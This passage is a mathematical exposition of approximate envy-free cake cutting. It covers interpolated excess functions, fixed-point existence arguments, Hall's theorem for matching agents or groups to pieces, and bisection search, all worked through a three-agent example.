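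Consistent tie-breaking matters when moving a cut doesn't change the pieces' values. Suppose half of an agent's value lies in the first quarter of the cake and half in the last. With the second cut at 0.75, pieces 1 and 3 tie whether the first cut is at 0.25 or at 0.5. If the agent chose piece 1 in the first case and piece 3 in the second, demand for piece 1 would fall although the piece had grown. Igarashi and Meunier use a more elaborate rule that breaks some ties differently in different parts of the square, because their proof for two layers requires the choices on two opposite sides to mirror each other.

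As a running example, suppose A, B and C divide a cake into three pieces and take one each. A values every interval at its length. B's value has density 3/2 on the left half of the cake and 1/2 on the right half, and C's has density 1/2 on the left half and 3/2 on the right. Let r = 1/4, and let ties go to the lower index. The table shows the four corners of the cell with x_1 between 0.25 and 0.5 and x_2 between 0.5 and 0.75.

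| Grid point | A's values | B's values | C's values | Choices of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0.5) | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.375, 0.375, 0.25 | 0.125, 0.125, 0.75 | 3, 1, 3 |
| (0.25, 0.75) | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.375, 0.5, 0.125 | 0.125, 0.5, 0.375 | 2, 2, 2 |
| (0.5, 0.75) | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.75, 0.125, 0.125 | 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 | 1, 1, 2 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.75, 0, 0.25 | 0.25, 0, 0.75 | 1, 1, 3 |

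Three of these choices are ties: B's at (0.25, 0.5), C's at (0.5, 0.75) and A's at (0.5, 0.5).

### Counting and interpolating

At a grid point x, let g_i(x) be the number of agents who name piece i. The vector g = (g_1, ..., g_{d+1}) is the count function, and its entries always sum to n. These are the counts at all 25 grid points of the example:

| | x_1 = 0 | x_1 = 0.25 | x_1 = 0.5 | x_1 = 0.75 | x_1 = 1 |
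|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x_2 = 1 | (0, 3, 0) | (0, 3, 0) | (2, 1, 0) | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) |
| x_2 = 0.75 | (0, 3, 0) | (0, 3, 0) | (2, 1, 0) | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) |
| x_2 = 0.5 | (0, 2, 1) | (1, 0, 2) | (2, 0, 1) | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) |
| x_2 = 0.25 | (0, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 3) | (2, 0, 1) | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) |
| x_2 = 0 | (0, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 3) | (2, 0, 1) | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) |

No grid point has the balanced count (1, 1, 1), so we have to look for it between the grid points, where g is not yet defined.

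Hollender and colleagues fill the gaps with the standard triangulation of the cube, which is Kuhn's triangulation in the coordinates x_i instead of the cuts. Starting from a cell's lowest corner P_0, we raise each coordinate by r, one at a time and in any order, to get the corners P_0, P_1, ..., P_d of one simplex. There are d! possible orders, so a square splits into two triangles and a three-dimensional cube into six tetrahedra. Every simplex in the cell contains both P_0 and the opposite corner P_d.

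Every point x of a simplex is a weighted average of its corners, with weights that are not negative and sum to 1. We define g(x) as the average of the corners' counts with the same weights. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* (Deligkas, Filos-Ratsikas and Hollender, 2020), which uses this interpolation for a related problem of splitting a cake into two equal shares, gives a short recipe for the weights:

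1. Find the cell that contains x, and compute z = (x − P_0)/r. Its coordinates lie between 0 and 1.
2. Sort the coordinates of z from largest to smallest. This is the order in which to raise the coordinates to get the corners of the simplex.
3. Give P_0 a weight of 1 minus the largest coordinate of z. Give each later corner the difference between one coordinate in the sorted list and the next, and give P_d the smallest coordinate.

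Take x = (0.3125, 0.625) in the example. Here P_0 = (0.25, 0.5) and z = (0.25, 0.5). The second coordinate is larger, so it goes up first, and the corners are (0.25, 0.5), (0.25, 0.75) and (0.5, 0.75). Their weights are 1 − 0.5 = 1/2, 0.5 − 0.25 = 1/4 and 1/4. Hence

g(x) = 1/2 · (1, 0, 2) + 1/4 · (0, 3, 0) + 1/4 · (2, 1, 0) = (1, 1, 1).

If two coordinates of z are equal, they can be sorted in either order, and x lies on a face shared by two simplices. In each simplex, the corner outside the shared face has weight zero, so both simplices give the same g(x). The same holds where two cells meet, so g is continuous on the whole cube.

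The last step is to subtract the number of agents who should receive each piece. With group sizes k_1, ..., k_{d+1}, the excess function is

f_i(x) = g_i(x) − k_i for i = 1, ..., d.

The function f omits the last piece because the counts sum to n, so if the first d pieces have exactly the right demand, the last one does too. This leaves d equations in d unknowns. In the example every k_i is 1, so f is zero when the cuts are at 0.3125 and 0.625. A check of the 32 triangles shows that f has no other zero.

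The interpolated counts are balanced at this point, but the agents' actual choices there are not. If we asked the three agents about this division, A and C would both choose piece 3 and B would choose piece 1, which gives the count (1, 0, 2) again. The position of the zero also depends on how we triangulate. In the plane we could split each square along its other diagonal, as Igarashi and Meunier do. One of the two triangles in our cell would then have the counts (1, 0, 2), (0, 3, 0) and (2, 0, 1) at its corners. Their average is (1, 1, 1), so the zero would be at (1/3, 7/12), in the same cell. The assignment uses the choices at the corners around the zero, and an approximate zero is enough for this, with a tolerance that depends only on d.

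### The cost of one evaluation

At a grid point, each of the n agents evaluates d + 1 pieces, which takes n(d + 1) evaluation queries. At any other point, f depends on the counts at no more than d + 1 corners, so computing it takes at most n(d + 1)² queries. For the zero in the example, this bound is 3 · 9 = 27. Interpolating over all the corners of a cell would require the counts at 2^d corners. An algorithm needs no cut queries and can compute f at just the points it visits, so it never has to fill in the whole table, which has (1/r + 1)^d entries.

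### How steep f can be

Suppose x_j increases by t while x stays in the same simplex and the other coordinates stay fixed. Among the corners P_0, ..., P_d, exactly one step raises coordinate j. Call its endpoints P and P′. By the recipe for the weights, the increase in x_j shifts a weight of t/r from P to P′ and leaves the other weights unchanged. Therefore

change in f = (t/r) · (f(P′) − f(P)).

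Each count lies between 0 and n, so no coordinate of f changes by more than nt/r. When a single variable changes, the slope is at most n/r, which is 12 in the example.

Hollender and colleagues state n/r as the Lipschitz constant of f. They measure distance by the maximum norm, which is the largest change in any one coordinate, and the constant can then be larger than n/r because several variables may move at once. For example, in the triangle that contains the zero, the count for piece 2 rises from 0 to 3 when x_2 goes up by 1/4, and then falls from 3 to 1 when x_1 goes up by 1/4. If we raise x_2 by a small amount t and lower x_1 by t, f_2 increases by 12t + 8t = 20t, although neither coordinate has moved by more than t.

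Adding up the d variables gives the safe bound dn/r, or 24 in the example. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* gives the same bound for interpolated functions in general, as the width of the range times the dimension, divided by the side of the cells. The correction has little effect on the number of steps in a search, because bisection depends on the logarithm of the Lipschitz constant. Since log(dn/r) exceeds log(n/r) only by log d, a search with three pieces needs one more halving.

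Either way, f becomes steeper as the grid becomes finer. Halving r doubles the bound on the slope, because the counts change by the same amount over half the distance.

### What hunger gives on the boundary

On the boundary of the cube we know something about demand without asking anyone. If x_i = 0, the i-th cut coincides with the one before it, or with the left end of the cake if i = 1. Piece i is then empty, nobody names it, and

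f_i(x) = −k_i < 0.

If x_i = 1, the i-th cut is at the right end of the cake, so all the pieces after piece i are empty. All n agents name one of the first i pieces, and

f_1(x) + ... + f_i(x) = n − (k_1 + ... + k_i) ≥ 0.

So far this covers only the grid points on the boundary. For the points between them, we must also show that simplex corners off the boundary have no influence. In a simplex, the corners that come after the step in coordinate i have weights that sum to z_i. If x_i = 0, then z_i = 0 and these corners have no weight, so only corners with i-th coordinate 0 remain. If x_i = 1, we take the last cell in that direction, where z_i = 1, and only corners with i-th coordinate 1 have any weight. Hence f on each side of the cube is an average of its values at grid points on that side. *A Topological Characterization of Modulo-p Arguments and Implications for Necklace Splitting* (Filos-Ratsikas,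 Hollender, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2020) expresses this geometrically for the sides with x_i = 0, where Kuhn's triangulation of the cube coincides with Kuhn's triangulation of the side.

Hollender and colleagues call a function sum-switching if it satisfies these two conditions for every i:

- f_i(x) ≤ 0 where x_i = 0;
- f_1(x) + ... + f_i(x) ≥ 0 where x_i = 1.

A simpler condition, called positive-switching, would require f_i(x) alone to be at least 0 where x_i = 1. The excess function does not satisfy it. At (0.75, 1) in the example, all three agents name piece 1, so f_2 = −1 even though x_2 = 1. Piece 2 extends to the end of the cake there, but this makes only the total demand for pieces 1 and 2 certain, and piece 1 is so large that nobody wants piece 2.

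The proof of sum-switching uses the fact that agents never name an empty piece. This fact follows from hunger alone, so agents need not prefer larger pieces to smaller ones.

### Why there must be a zero

The Poincaré–Miranda theorem states that every continuous positive-switching function on a cube has a zero. In one dimension, this is the intermediate value theorem. Henri Poincaré stated the general theorem in 1883, and Carlo Miranda showed in 1940 that it is equivalent to Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. *A remark on the invariance of dimension* (2013) derives Brouwer's theorem by applying the Poincaré–Miranda theorem to x − g(x), where g is a continuous map from the cube to itself. The zeros of this function are the fixed points of g.

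For sum-switching functions we can go in the other direction and look for a fixed point of x − f(x). Since x − f(x) may lie outside the cube, we let h(x) be the point whose i-th coordinate is x_i − f_i(x), replaced by 0 if it is negative and by 1 if it is greater than 1. Where too many agents want piece i, h moves x_i down, and where too few want it, h moves x_i up. The map h is continuous and takes the cube into itself. Brouwer's theorem holds for cubes as well as for simplices, so some point x satisfies h(x) = x.

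At this point, each coordinate falls under one of three cases:

- If 0 < x_i < 1, there was no clipping in coordinate i. Then x_i − f_i(x) = x_i, so f_i(x) = 0.
- If x_i = 0, then 0 − f_i(x) ≤ 0, so f_i(x) ≥ 0. Sum-switching gives f_i(x) ≤ 0, so f_i(x) = 0.
- If x_i = 1, then 1 − f_i(x) ≥ 1, so f_i(x) ≤ 0.

Every f_i(x) is therefore at most 0, and it can be negative only when x_i = 1. Suppose some f_i(x) is negative, and take the smallest such i. Then f_1(x), ..., f_{i−1}(x) are all zero, so f_1(x) + ... + f_i(x) = f_i(x) < 0. But x_i = 1, so by sum-switching the same sum is at least 0. This is a contradiction, so f(x) = 0.

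The side x_2 = 1 of the example shows how the sum condition rules out a fixed point with f_2 < 0. f_2 is negative on part of this side, which on its own would allow such a point. However, f_1 = 0 on this side only at (0.375, 1), halfway between grid points with counts (0, 3, 0) and (2, 1, 0). The interpolated count there is (1, 2, 0), so f_2 = 1, and h moves x_2 from 1 to 0.

One can also derive the result from the Poincaré–Miranda theorem by changing the function slightly. Let

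F_i(x) = f_i(x) + x_i · (f_1(x) + ... + f_{i−1}(x)),

with F_1 = f_1. Where x_i = 0, the second term vanishes and F_i = f_i ≤ 0. Where x_i = 1, F_i is the sum f_1 + ... + f_i, which is at least 0. Hence F is positive-switching and has a zero. At that zero f_1 = 0, therefore f_2 = 0, and so on up to f_d, so it is also a zero of f. The price is that F can lose some of the monotonicity of f. In the example, when x_1 rises from 0.25 to 0.5 with x_2 = 0.5, f_2 stays at −1 but F_2 rises from −1 to −0.5.

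Both arguments use only continuity and sum-switching, and they apply to any hungry agents and any number of pieces. Combined with the earlier limit argument, they give another proof of the existence theorem for groups. They do not give an efficient way to find the zero.

### What monotone preferences add

With monotone preferences, we can predict how some coordinates of f respond to some of the variables. Hollender and colleagues call f alternating-monotone if

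- f_i never decreases when x_i increases, for i = 1, ..., d;
- f_i never increases when x_{i−1} increases, for i = 2, ..., d.

In a d × d table that pairs each coordinate f_i with each variable x_j, the first line of conditions covers the d diagonal entries and the second covers d − 1 off-diagonal entries. That makes 2d − 1 conditions out of a possible d², or three out of four when there are three pieces (d = 2).

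The proof relies on the fact that if a piece grows and no other piece does, an agent who named it before will still name it afterwards. Ties go to the lower index, so before the change she valued this piece at least as much as every other non-empty piece, and strictly more than those with a lower index. These comparisons still hold after the change because, by monotonicity, the piece's value to her has not fallen and no other piece's value has risen. No other piece has become non-empty either, so she makes the same choice.

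Suppose x_i increases by one grid step r, from one grid point to the next. If some earlier coordinate is larger than x_i, it is larger by at least r, so no cut moves. Otherwise, the i-th cut moves from x_i to x_i + r, together with any later cuts at the same place. Piece i gains the strip between x_i and x_i + r, and exactly one later piece loses it. Any pieces between these two were empty and remain empty.

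This gives the diagonal conditions. When x_i rises, either the division stays the same or piece i is the only piece that grows, so everyone who named piece i still names it and g_i cannot fall.

For the ex-diagonal conditions, we check that g_{i+1} cannot rise when x_i rises. If piece i + 1 loses the strip, it is the only piece that grows when the step is reversed, so everyone who names it after the original step must have named it before. If a later piece loses the strip, piece i + 1 is empty before and after the step, and nobody names it. If no cut moves, nothing changes.

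The formula for the slope extends both results from the grid to the whole cube. Inside a simplex, f changes in the same direction as it does along the grid step from P to P′. A longer move in one coordinate passes through several simplices, and f changes in the right direction in each. Igarashi and Meunier prove monotonicity in one cut only along the grid lines where the other coordinate is a multiple of the grid's side, which is all their search uses.

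In the table of counts, the first entry never falls from left to right along a row, and the second never rises. The second entry also never falls going up a column, but the first has no such pattern. At x_1 = 0.25, the first entry is 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 from bottom to top, and the 1 comes from B's choice. As the second cut moves right, B chooses piece 3 while it is large, then piece 1, and finally piece 2 once it has grown enough. Deng and colleagues had earlier observed this order for three agents: as the second cut moves from left to right, an agent's choice can pass only from the last piece to the fixed one and then to the growing one. Demand for the fixed piece may therefore rise and then fall, so f_1 need not be monotone in x_2. For larger d, (d − 1)² of the d² monotonicity conditions can fail in this way.

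The argument needs monotone choices, which is a weaker requirement than monotone values. Igarashi and Meunier call an agent's preferences monotone if a piece she likes best remains her favourite after it grows at the expense of the others. The landowner who values a plot of length ℓ at ℓ(1 − ℓ) can have monotone choices even though her values are not monotone. If a division contains plots of lengths a and b, she values the first more than the second by (a − b)(1 − a − b), which is never negative when a is the greater length. If she breaks ties in favour of the longer plot, she always chooses a longest one.

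Hunger alone does not guarantee these conditions. Suppose an agent values a piece at its length up to 1/2, but her value then declines steadily to 0.1 at length 3/4 and stays there. She is hungry, since she values every non-empty piece above zero. With x_2 = 0.75, she chooses piece 1 when x_1 = 0.5. When x_1 rises to 0.75, piece 1 is worth only 0.1 to her, so she switches to piece 3 and her contribution to f_1 falls. A zero still exists with such agents, but f_1 may no longer be monotone in x_1.

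## From an approximate zero to an assignment: Hall's theorem at work

At a zero of the excess function f, demand matches the group sizes, but the zero does not determine who gets which piece, and a numerical search finds only an approximate zero. Hall's theorem solves both problems. Hollender and colleagues prove that every 1/(2d²)-root of f gives an r-near envy-free division into d + 1 pieces, where r is the side of the grid's cells. For three pieces, d = 2, so the demand for pieces 1 and 2 only has to be within 1/8 of an agent of its target.

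### From average demand to Hall's condition

Let x be a 1/(2d²)-root, and take the small simplex of the triangulation that contains x. We build a graph by joining each agent to every piece she named at one or more corners of this simplex. We want to show that the graph allows an assignment with exactly k_j agents at piece j, for every j.

For each of the first d pieces, the definition of a root gives g_i(x) ≥ k_i − 1/(2d²). The last piece gets whatever demand the others leave, so their d errors can add up:

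g_{d+1}(x) ≥ k_{d+1} − d · 1/(2d²) = k_{d+1} − 1/(2d).

No piece is therefore short by more than 1/(2d).

Let I be any set of pieces, and let K be the sum of their targets k_i. The total demand for I at x falls short of K by at most |I|/(2d). There are d + 1 pieces, and d + 1 < 2d when d is at least 2, so the shortfall is less than 1 and the total demand for I is greater than K − 1.

This total is a weighted average, over the corners of the simplex, of the number of agents who name a piece in I at each corner. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so at some corner this number is greater than K − 1, and since it is a whole number, it is at least K. An agent names only one piece at each corner, so these are at least K different agents, and the graph joins all of them to pieces in I. This is Hall's condition for groups. Different sets of pieces may reach their targets at different corners,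 but the condition still holds because the graph contains the choices from all the corners.

Suppose nine volunteers have to fill three shifts of 2, 3 and 4 people, and the interpolated counts at the root are 1.9, 3.1 and 4. The 1.9 is an average of whole numbers, so at some corner at least two volunteers name the first shift. The counts for the first and third shifts add up to 5.9, so at some corner at least six volunteers name one of those two.

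Hall's theorem now assigns each agent a piece that she chose at some corner of the simplex. Moving from x to that corner changes no coordinate by more than r, so no cut moves by more than r, and after the move she envies nobody. Different agents may need different corners, which is why the definition of r-near envy-freeness treats each agent separately.

### How accurate the root has to be

The proof needs only that no set of pieces is short by a whole agent, and the tolerance 1/(2d²) is smaller than this requires. The errors of all d + 1 pieces sum to zero, so if a set I of pieces contains the last piece, its shortfall equals the surplus of the pieces outside I. In either case, the shortfall of I is, up to sign, a sum of at most d coordinates of f, so any tolerance below 1/d is enough. For three pieces, any tolerance below 1/2 is enough, whereas 1/(2d²) is 1/8.

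A tolerance of exactly 1/2 can fail. Let A value the left half of the cake evenly and the rest at zero, and let B and C value only the last tenth. With r = 1/4, consider the triangle with corners (0, 0.5), (0.25, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.75). A names piece 2 at the first corner and, since ties go to the lower index, piece 1 at the other two. B and C name piece 3 at all three. At (0.125, 0.5) the interpolated counts are (1/2, 1/2, 2), so f = (−1/2, −1/2). B and C accept only piece 3, so no perfect matching exists.

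The tolerance depends only on the number of pieces, so it does not shrink when there are more agents or when they want more precise cuts. The precision of the cuts comes from r, which we fix when we build the grid. If the cuts have to be right to within a millionth of the cake instead of a thousandth, we make the grid a thousand times finer and still look for a 1/8-root.

The extra precision takes more computation, because f becomes steeper as r shrinks. For three agents and r = 1/1000, the bound dn/r on the Lipschitz constant of f is 6,000, so every point within 1/48,000 of an exact zero is a 1/8-root. For r = 1/1,000,000, that distance shrinks to 1/48,000,000. Halving an interval until it is that short takes 26 steps, compared with 16 for r = 1/1000.

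The root is needed only to identify the right simplex. The graph depends on the choices at the corners, not on where x lies between them, and no two points of a cell differ by more than r in any coordinate. So if the graph satisfies Hall's condition, every point of the cell gives an r-near envy-free division with the same assignment. Igarashi and Meunier use this freedom in their algorithm for three pieces, which narrows the search to one small square and returns any of its corners.

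### The matching step in the example

In the running example, f is zero at (0.3125, 0.625), where the three corners of the triangle have weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. At the corner with weight 1/2, A, B and C name pieces 3, 1 and 3. At one of the other corners they all name piece 2, and at the remaining one they name pieces 1, 1 and 2. Adding up the weights for each agent and piece gives this table:

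| Agent | Piece 1 | Piece 2 | Piece 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| B | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Each row sums to 1 because each agent names one piece per corner, and each column sums to 1 because f is zero. The positive entries are the lines of the graph, so A accepts all three pieces, B accepts pieces 1 and 2, and C accepts pieces 2 and 3.

If B takes piece 1, A and C can share out pieces 2 and 3 in either order. If B takes piece 2, C has to take piece 3 and A gets piece 1. This makes three perfect matchings. To compare them, we need the agents' values for the actual pieces when the cuts are at 0.3125 and 0.625:

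| Agent | Piece 1 | Piece 2 | Piece 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3125 | 0.3125 | 0.375 |
| B | 0.46875 | 0.34375 | 0.1875 |
| C | 0.15625 | 0.28125 | 0.5625 |

The resulting envies are:

| Owners from left to right | A's envy | B's envy | C's envy | Largest envy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| A, B, C | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 0.28125 | 0.28125 |

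Hall's theorem guarantees that a matching exists, but it doesn't identify the best one. The fractions in the table of choices don't identify it either. The table is a weighted average of the three matchings, with weights 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 in the order listed, so the matching with the most envy has the largest weight.

With three pieces, the general guarantee is that envy is at most 3Lr, whichever of the three matchings is chosen. B and C have L = 3/2, so for r = 1/4 the bound is 1.125, which is more than the whole cake is worth. For r = 1/1000 the bound is 0.0045, so a bad choice of matching matters much less.

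To find the best matching for given cuts, we ask each agent for the value of each piece, which takes only nine evaluation queries here. We then compute, without further queries, the smallest t for which a perfect matching exists when agents accept any piece within t of their favourite. At t = 0, A and C both accept only piece 3, so there is no perfect matching. At t = 0.0625, A accepts every piece, and we can give pieces 1, 2 and 3 to B, A and C respectively. Igarashi and Meunier similarly ask the agents which pieces they would accept at the final division and then compute an assignment in about n² steps.

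Moving the cuts can also reduce envy. The point (0.3125, 0.6875) lies in the same triangle, and the order B, A, C is exactly envy-free there. A values the middle piece at 0.375 and the others at 0.3125, while B and C each value their own end piece at 0.46875 and no other piece at more than 0.375. Yet f = (−0.25, 0.75) at this point, which is far from zero. A zero of f balances the interpolated choices, but it need not be where envy is lowest in the cell.

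### Groups of prescribed sizes

The proof covers groups as well as individuals because it uses the sizes k_j only as targets. Segal-Halevi and Suksompong (2020) proved the existence theorem for groups in *How to Cut a Cake Fairly: A Generalization to Groups*. In their example, 30 people want to use a basketball court on the same day, and the manager has to divide the day into three time slots with ten players each.

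An envy-free division of the day into 30 slots for the individual players may stop being envy-free when slots 1 to 10, 11 to 20 and 21 to 30 are merged. A player who likes slot 7 better than every other single slot may still prefer slots 11 to 20 together to slots 1 to 10 together.

Segal-Halevi and Suksompong instead give each player artificial preferences over the 30 slots. The player picks the best of the three merged blocks and claims the longest slot inside it. If there are ties, the player claims all the tied slots. A player who never picks an empty block never claims an empty slot, and the artificial preferences are closed if the original ones are. By the theorem for individuals, some division into 30 slots lets the players claim 30 different slots. Each block contains ten slots, so exactly ten players claim a slot in it, and all ten like that block best.

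This proof is short because it uses the theorem for individuals as a black box, but it works in a space of n − 1 dimensions, 29 in this example. Hall's theorem lets the grid method work in m − 1 dimensions, where m is the number of groups, so here it needs only a square. If we measure lengths in tenths of the day, the 29-dimensional grid has 635,745,396 points and the square grid has 121. Igarashi and Meunier say that their algorithm for three groups does not follow directly from the existence proof because of this difference in dimension. In the grid method, extra agents only add queries, and one evaluation of f for the 30 players takes at most 30 · 9 = 270 queries.

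The theorem only works if we can form the groups after seeing the players' preferences. If two groups are fixed in advance, and each contains one player who insists on the early morning and one who insists on the late evening, somebody will be envious wherever we cut the day. Players may, however, care about the size of their group. If the early slot is for eight people and the late one for ten, a player can take this into account when choosing, as long as they never choose an empty slot. The grid method allows this too, because piece j always goes to a group of size k_j. But players' preferences cannot depend on who else is in their group, because if everyone wants to play with Alice, those in the other groups will always envy her group.

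For two groups and monotone preferences, finding an exact solution takes one question per agent. Each agent marks a point where she likes the left and right parts equally. We cut between the k_1-th and (k_1 + 1)-th marks from the left, and give the left part to the agents with the k_1 leftmost marks.

*Cutting a Cake Fairly for Groups Revisited* (Segal-Halevi and Suksompong, 2023) shows that without monotonicity, the group sizes determine whether a finite protocol exists. If the left group has only one member, we ask every agent for the first point at which she is indifferent between the two parts, cut at the leftmost of these points, and give the left part to the agent who named it. Everyone else still likes the right part at least as much as the left. If the right group has only one member, the mirror-image protocol works.

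If both groups have at least two members, no finite protocol exists. An adversary can answer every question so that, at every point where the preferences are already settled, at least n − 1 agents strictly prefer the same part. If the cake is cut at such a point, at most one agent is willing to take the other part, but the group assigned to it must have at least two members.

Approximation removes this obstacle. With two groups, f has only one variable. It is negative at 0 and positive at 1, so bisection finds two neighbouring grid points between which f crosses zero. Hall's condition holds there, and the number of evaluations grows only as log(1/r), even for hungry agents whose preferences are not monotone.

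### Rounding the fractions directly

Igarashi and Meunier reach the assignment by a different route, which starts from the table of fractions. Let w_ij be the share of agent i's choices that goes to piece j, so that each row sums to 1, and let a_j be the sum of column j. They show that we can round the table to 0s and 1s so that:

- each agent gets exactly one piece, and it is one for which her entry was positive;
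- the number of agents at piece j is a_j rounded down or rounded up.

To prove this, they consider all tables of non-negative numbers that have positive entries only where w does, whose rows sum to 1, and whose column sums lie between a_j rounded down and a_j rounded up. These tables form a polytope, which is not empty because it contains w. Each entry appears in one row condition and one column condition, which makes the system totally unimodular, meaning that every square block of its coefficients has determinant 0, 1 or −1. By Cramer's rule, solving for a vertex of the polytope only involves dividing whole numbers by 1 or −1, so every vertex is a table of whole numbers. Since the rows sum to 1, these numbers are all 0 or 1.

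We can do the rounding for the running example by hand. Add 1/4 to A's share of piece 1 and to B's share of piece 2, and subtract 1/4 from A's share of piece 2 and from B's share of piece 1. All row and column sums stay the same, and the table becomes

| Agent | Piece 1 | Piece 2 | Piece 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The six positive entries now form a single cycle. Alternately adding and subtracting 1/2 along it gives A, B, C or B, C, A, depending on where we start. To reach B, A, C, we would have to reverse the signs in the first step.

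Simple rounding works as well as Hall's theorem if the column sums equal the group sizes. At an approximate root the column sums are slightly off, so rounding can produce the wrong group sizes. In the example, cuts at 0.32 and 0.63 give interpolated counts of 1.04, 1 and 0.96, so f is (0.04, 0), well within the tolerance. Rounding up for piece 1 and down for piece 3 could still assign both A and B to piece 1 and nobody to piece 3. Hall's condition rules this out because it uses the exact group sizes.

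### An agent who picks first

The rounding lemma is most useful when one agent picks first and nobody asks for her preferences in advance. She is the secretive agent of Woodall's theorem. Igarashi and Meunier call her the birthday agent, which fits an example by Asada and colleagues in which the birthday girl chooses her piece of cake first. Igarashi and Meunier extend the idea to groups, where the other n − 1 agents must be able to fill the remaining places with little envy whichever piece she takes.

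As with individual agents, we count only the choices of the other n − 1, and we lower each target k_j by 1/(d + 1). There are d + 1 pieces, so the new targets sum to n − 1. For three groups, the targets are k_j − 1/3. The new excess function is still sum-switching, because the new targets are all positive and sum to the number of agents counted. Only the constants we subtract have changed, so the function keeps its monotonicity and the same search methods find a root.

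At an exact zero, column j of the table w sums to k_j − 1/(d + 1), so rounding puts either k_j − 1 or k_j agents at piece j. Suppose the birthday agent takes piece j*. Since w is an average of vertices of the polytope and its column sum for j* is less than k_{j*}, at least one of these vertices places only k_{j*} − 1 agents at piece j*. The birthday agent then completes that group. Every other piece j has at most k_j agents, and the total is n, so all the groups have the right size.

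The lower targets also remove the difficulty with approximate roots. At a 1/(2d²)-root, each column sum differs from its target by at most 1/(2d), which is less than 1/(d + 1) when d is at least 2. Every column sum therefore stays strictly between k_j − 1 and k_j, and the rounding works as before. The tolerance for three pieces is again 1/8.

Suppose C is the birthday agent in the running example. A and B name pieces 3 and 1 at (0.25, 0.5), and they both name piece 2 at (0.25, 0.75). If we give these corners weights of 2/3 and 1/3, each piece has a demand of 2/3, as required. The cuts are at 1/4 and 7/12, and the table for A and B is:

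| Agent | Piece 1 | Piece 2 | Piece 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| B | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

If C takes piece 1, B gets piece 2 and A gets piece 3. If C takes piece 2, B gets piece 1 and A gets piece 3. If C takes piece 3, B gets piece 1 and A gets piece 2. C values the pieces at 0.125, 0.25 and 0.625, so she takes piece 3. A's envy is then 1/12, B's is 1/24, and C has none.

The birthday agent never envies anyone, because she chooses from the actual pieces. Only the other agents have to satisfy the assumptions, so she need not be hungry, and her values need not be monotone or even continuous.

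If the group sizes only have to be as equal as possible, Igarashi and Meunier use the target (n − 1)/m for every piece. Rounding then gives groups whose sizes differ by at most one. With 11 agents and three groups, the target is 10/3. The birthday agent's group has four members, and the other two have three and four. Which of those two is larger may depend on her choice.

Segal-Halevi and colleagues show that when each piece goes to one person, an acceptable assignment exists if every group of k known agents jointly accepts at least k + 1 pieces, for each k from 1 to n − 1. Whichever piece the unknown agent takes, the group still has at least k acceptable pieces left, as Hall's condition requires. In the example, A and B each accept two pieces, and together they accept all three.

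*Lower bounds on the number of envy-free divisions* uses this condition to show that hungry agents with closed preferences always have at least two exact envy-free divisions, counting different assignments of the same pieces as different divisions. This is immediate if two different sets of cuts work. If only one set works, the theorem must provide that set whichever agent we choose as the birthday agent. Every other agent must then accept at least two pieces, because otherwise the birthday agent could take the only piece that someone accepts. If we then make one of these others the birthday agent, she can take either of two pieces that she likes best, and the rest can share the remaining pieces without envy in both cases, which gives two divisions.

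The number two is the best possible. When there are exactly two envy-free divisions, the graph of agents and acceptable pieces is a single cycle through every agent and piece, which has exactly two perfect matchings. The three rigid agents in Stromquist's impossibility proof are an example. At the only cuts that work, A accepts pieces 1 and 2, B accepts pieces 2 and 3, and C accepts pieces 1 and 3.

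## Finding the zero for three pieces

Hall's theorem turns a 1/8-root of f into an assignment, so we only need to find the root. We could ask every agent about every grid point and then compute a zero without further queries. With three pieces, the grid has (1/r + 1)² points, and each requires 3n evaluation queries. For three agents and r = 1/1000, that is 9,018,009 queries, and each further decimal digit multiplies the number by about a hundred. If the agents' preferences are monotone, a search needs only a few thousand queries.

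### One bisection inside another

A row is the set of points with the same x_2. In every row, f_1 is negative at x_1 = 0 and positive at x_1 = 1, so bisection finds a point where f_1 = 0. Hollender and colleagues then check the sign of f_2 at that point. In the bottom row, where x_2 = 0, f_2 is always negative. In the top row, where x_2 = 1, the sum f_1 + f_2 is positive, so f_2 is positive wherever f_1 = 0. They can therefore use a second bisection, over the rows, to search for a point where f_1 and f_2 are both zero. They move to a higher row if f_2 is negative at the zero of f_1, and to a lower row if it is positive.

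For A, B and C in the running example, the search goes like this:

| x_2 | x_1 | f_1 | f_2 | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | lower x_1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −1 | higher row |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | lower x_1 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | −1 | 2 | higher x_1 |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 0 | 1 | lower row |
| 0.625 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | lower x_1 |
| 0.625 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.5 | higher x_1 |
| 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.5 | −0.5 | lower x_1 |
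| 0.625 | 0.3125 | 0 | 0 | stop |

The three rows take two, three and four trial values of x_1, and the ninth evaluation reaches the exact zero at (0.3125, 0.625). All nine evaluations use the counts at the same four grid points, the corners of the cell that contains the zero. If we store the agents' answers, the search takes 36 evaluation queries, whereas asking about all 25 grid points would take 225.

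The search lands exactly on the zero only by luck. If we split the squares of the grid along their other diagonal, the zero moves to (1/3, 7/12), and repeated halving never reaches a coordinate of 1/3. In general we have to stop at an approximate root, and also deal with a zero of f_1 that jumps between neighbouring rows.

### Signs on a finer grid

Hollender and colleagues replace each coordinate of f with a sign, which is −1 if the coordinate is below −1/8, +1 if it is above 1/8, and 0 otherwise. A point where both signs are 0 is a 1/8-root.

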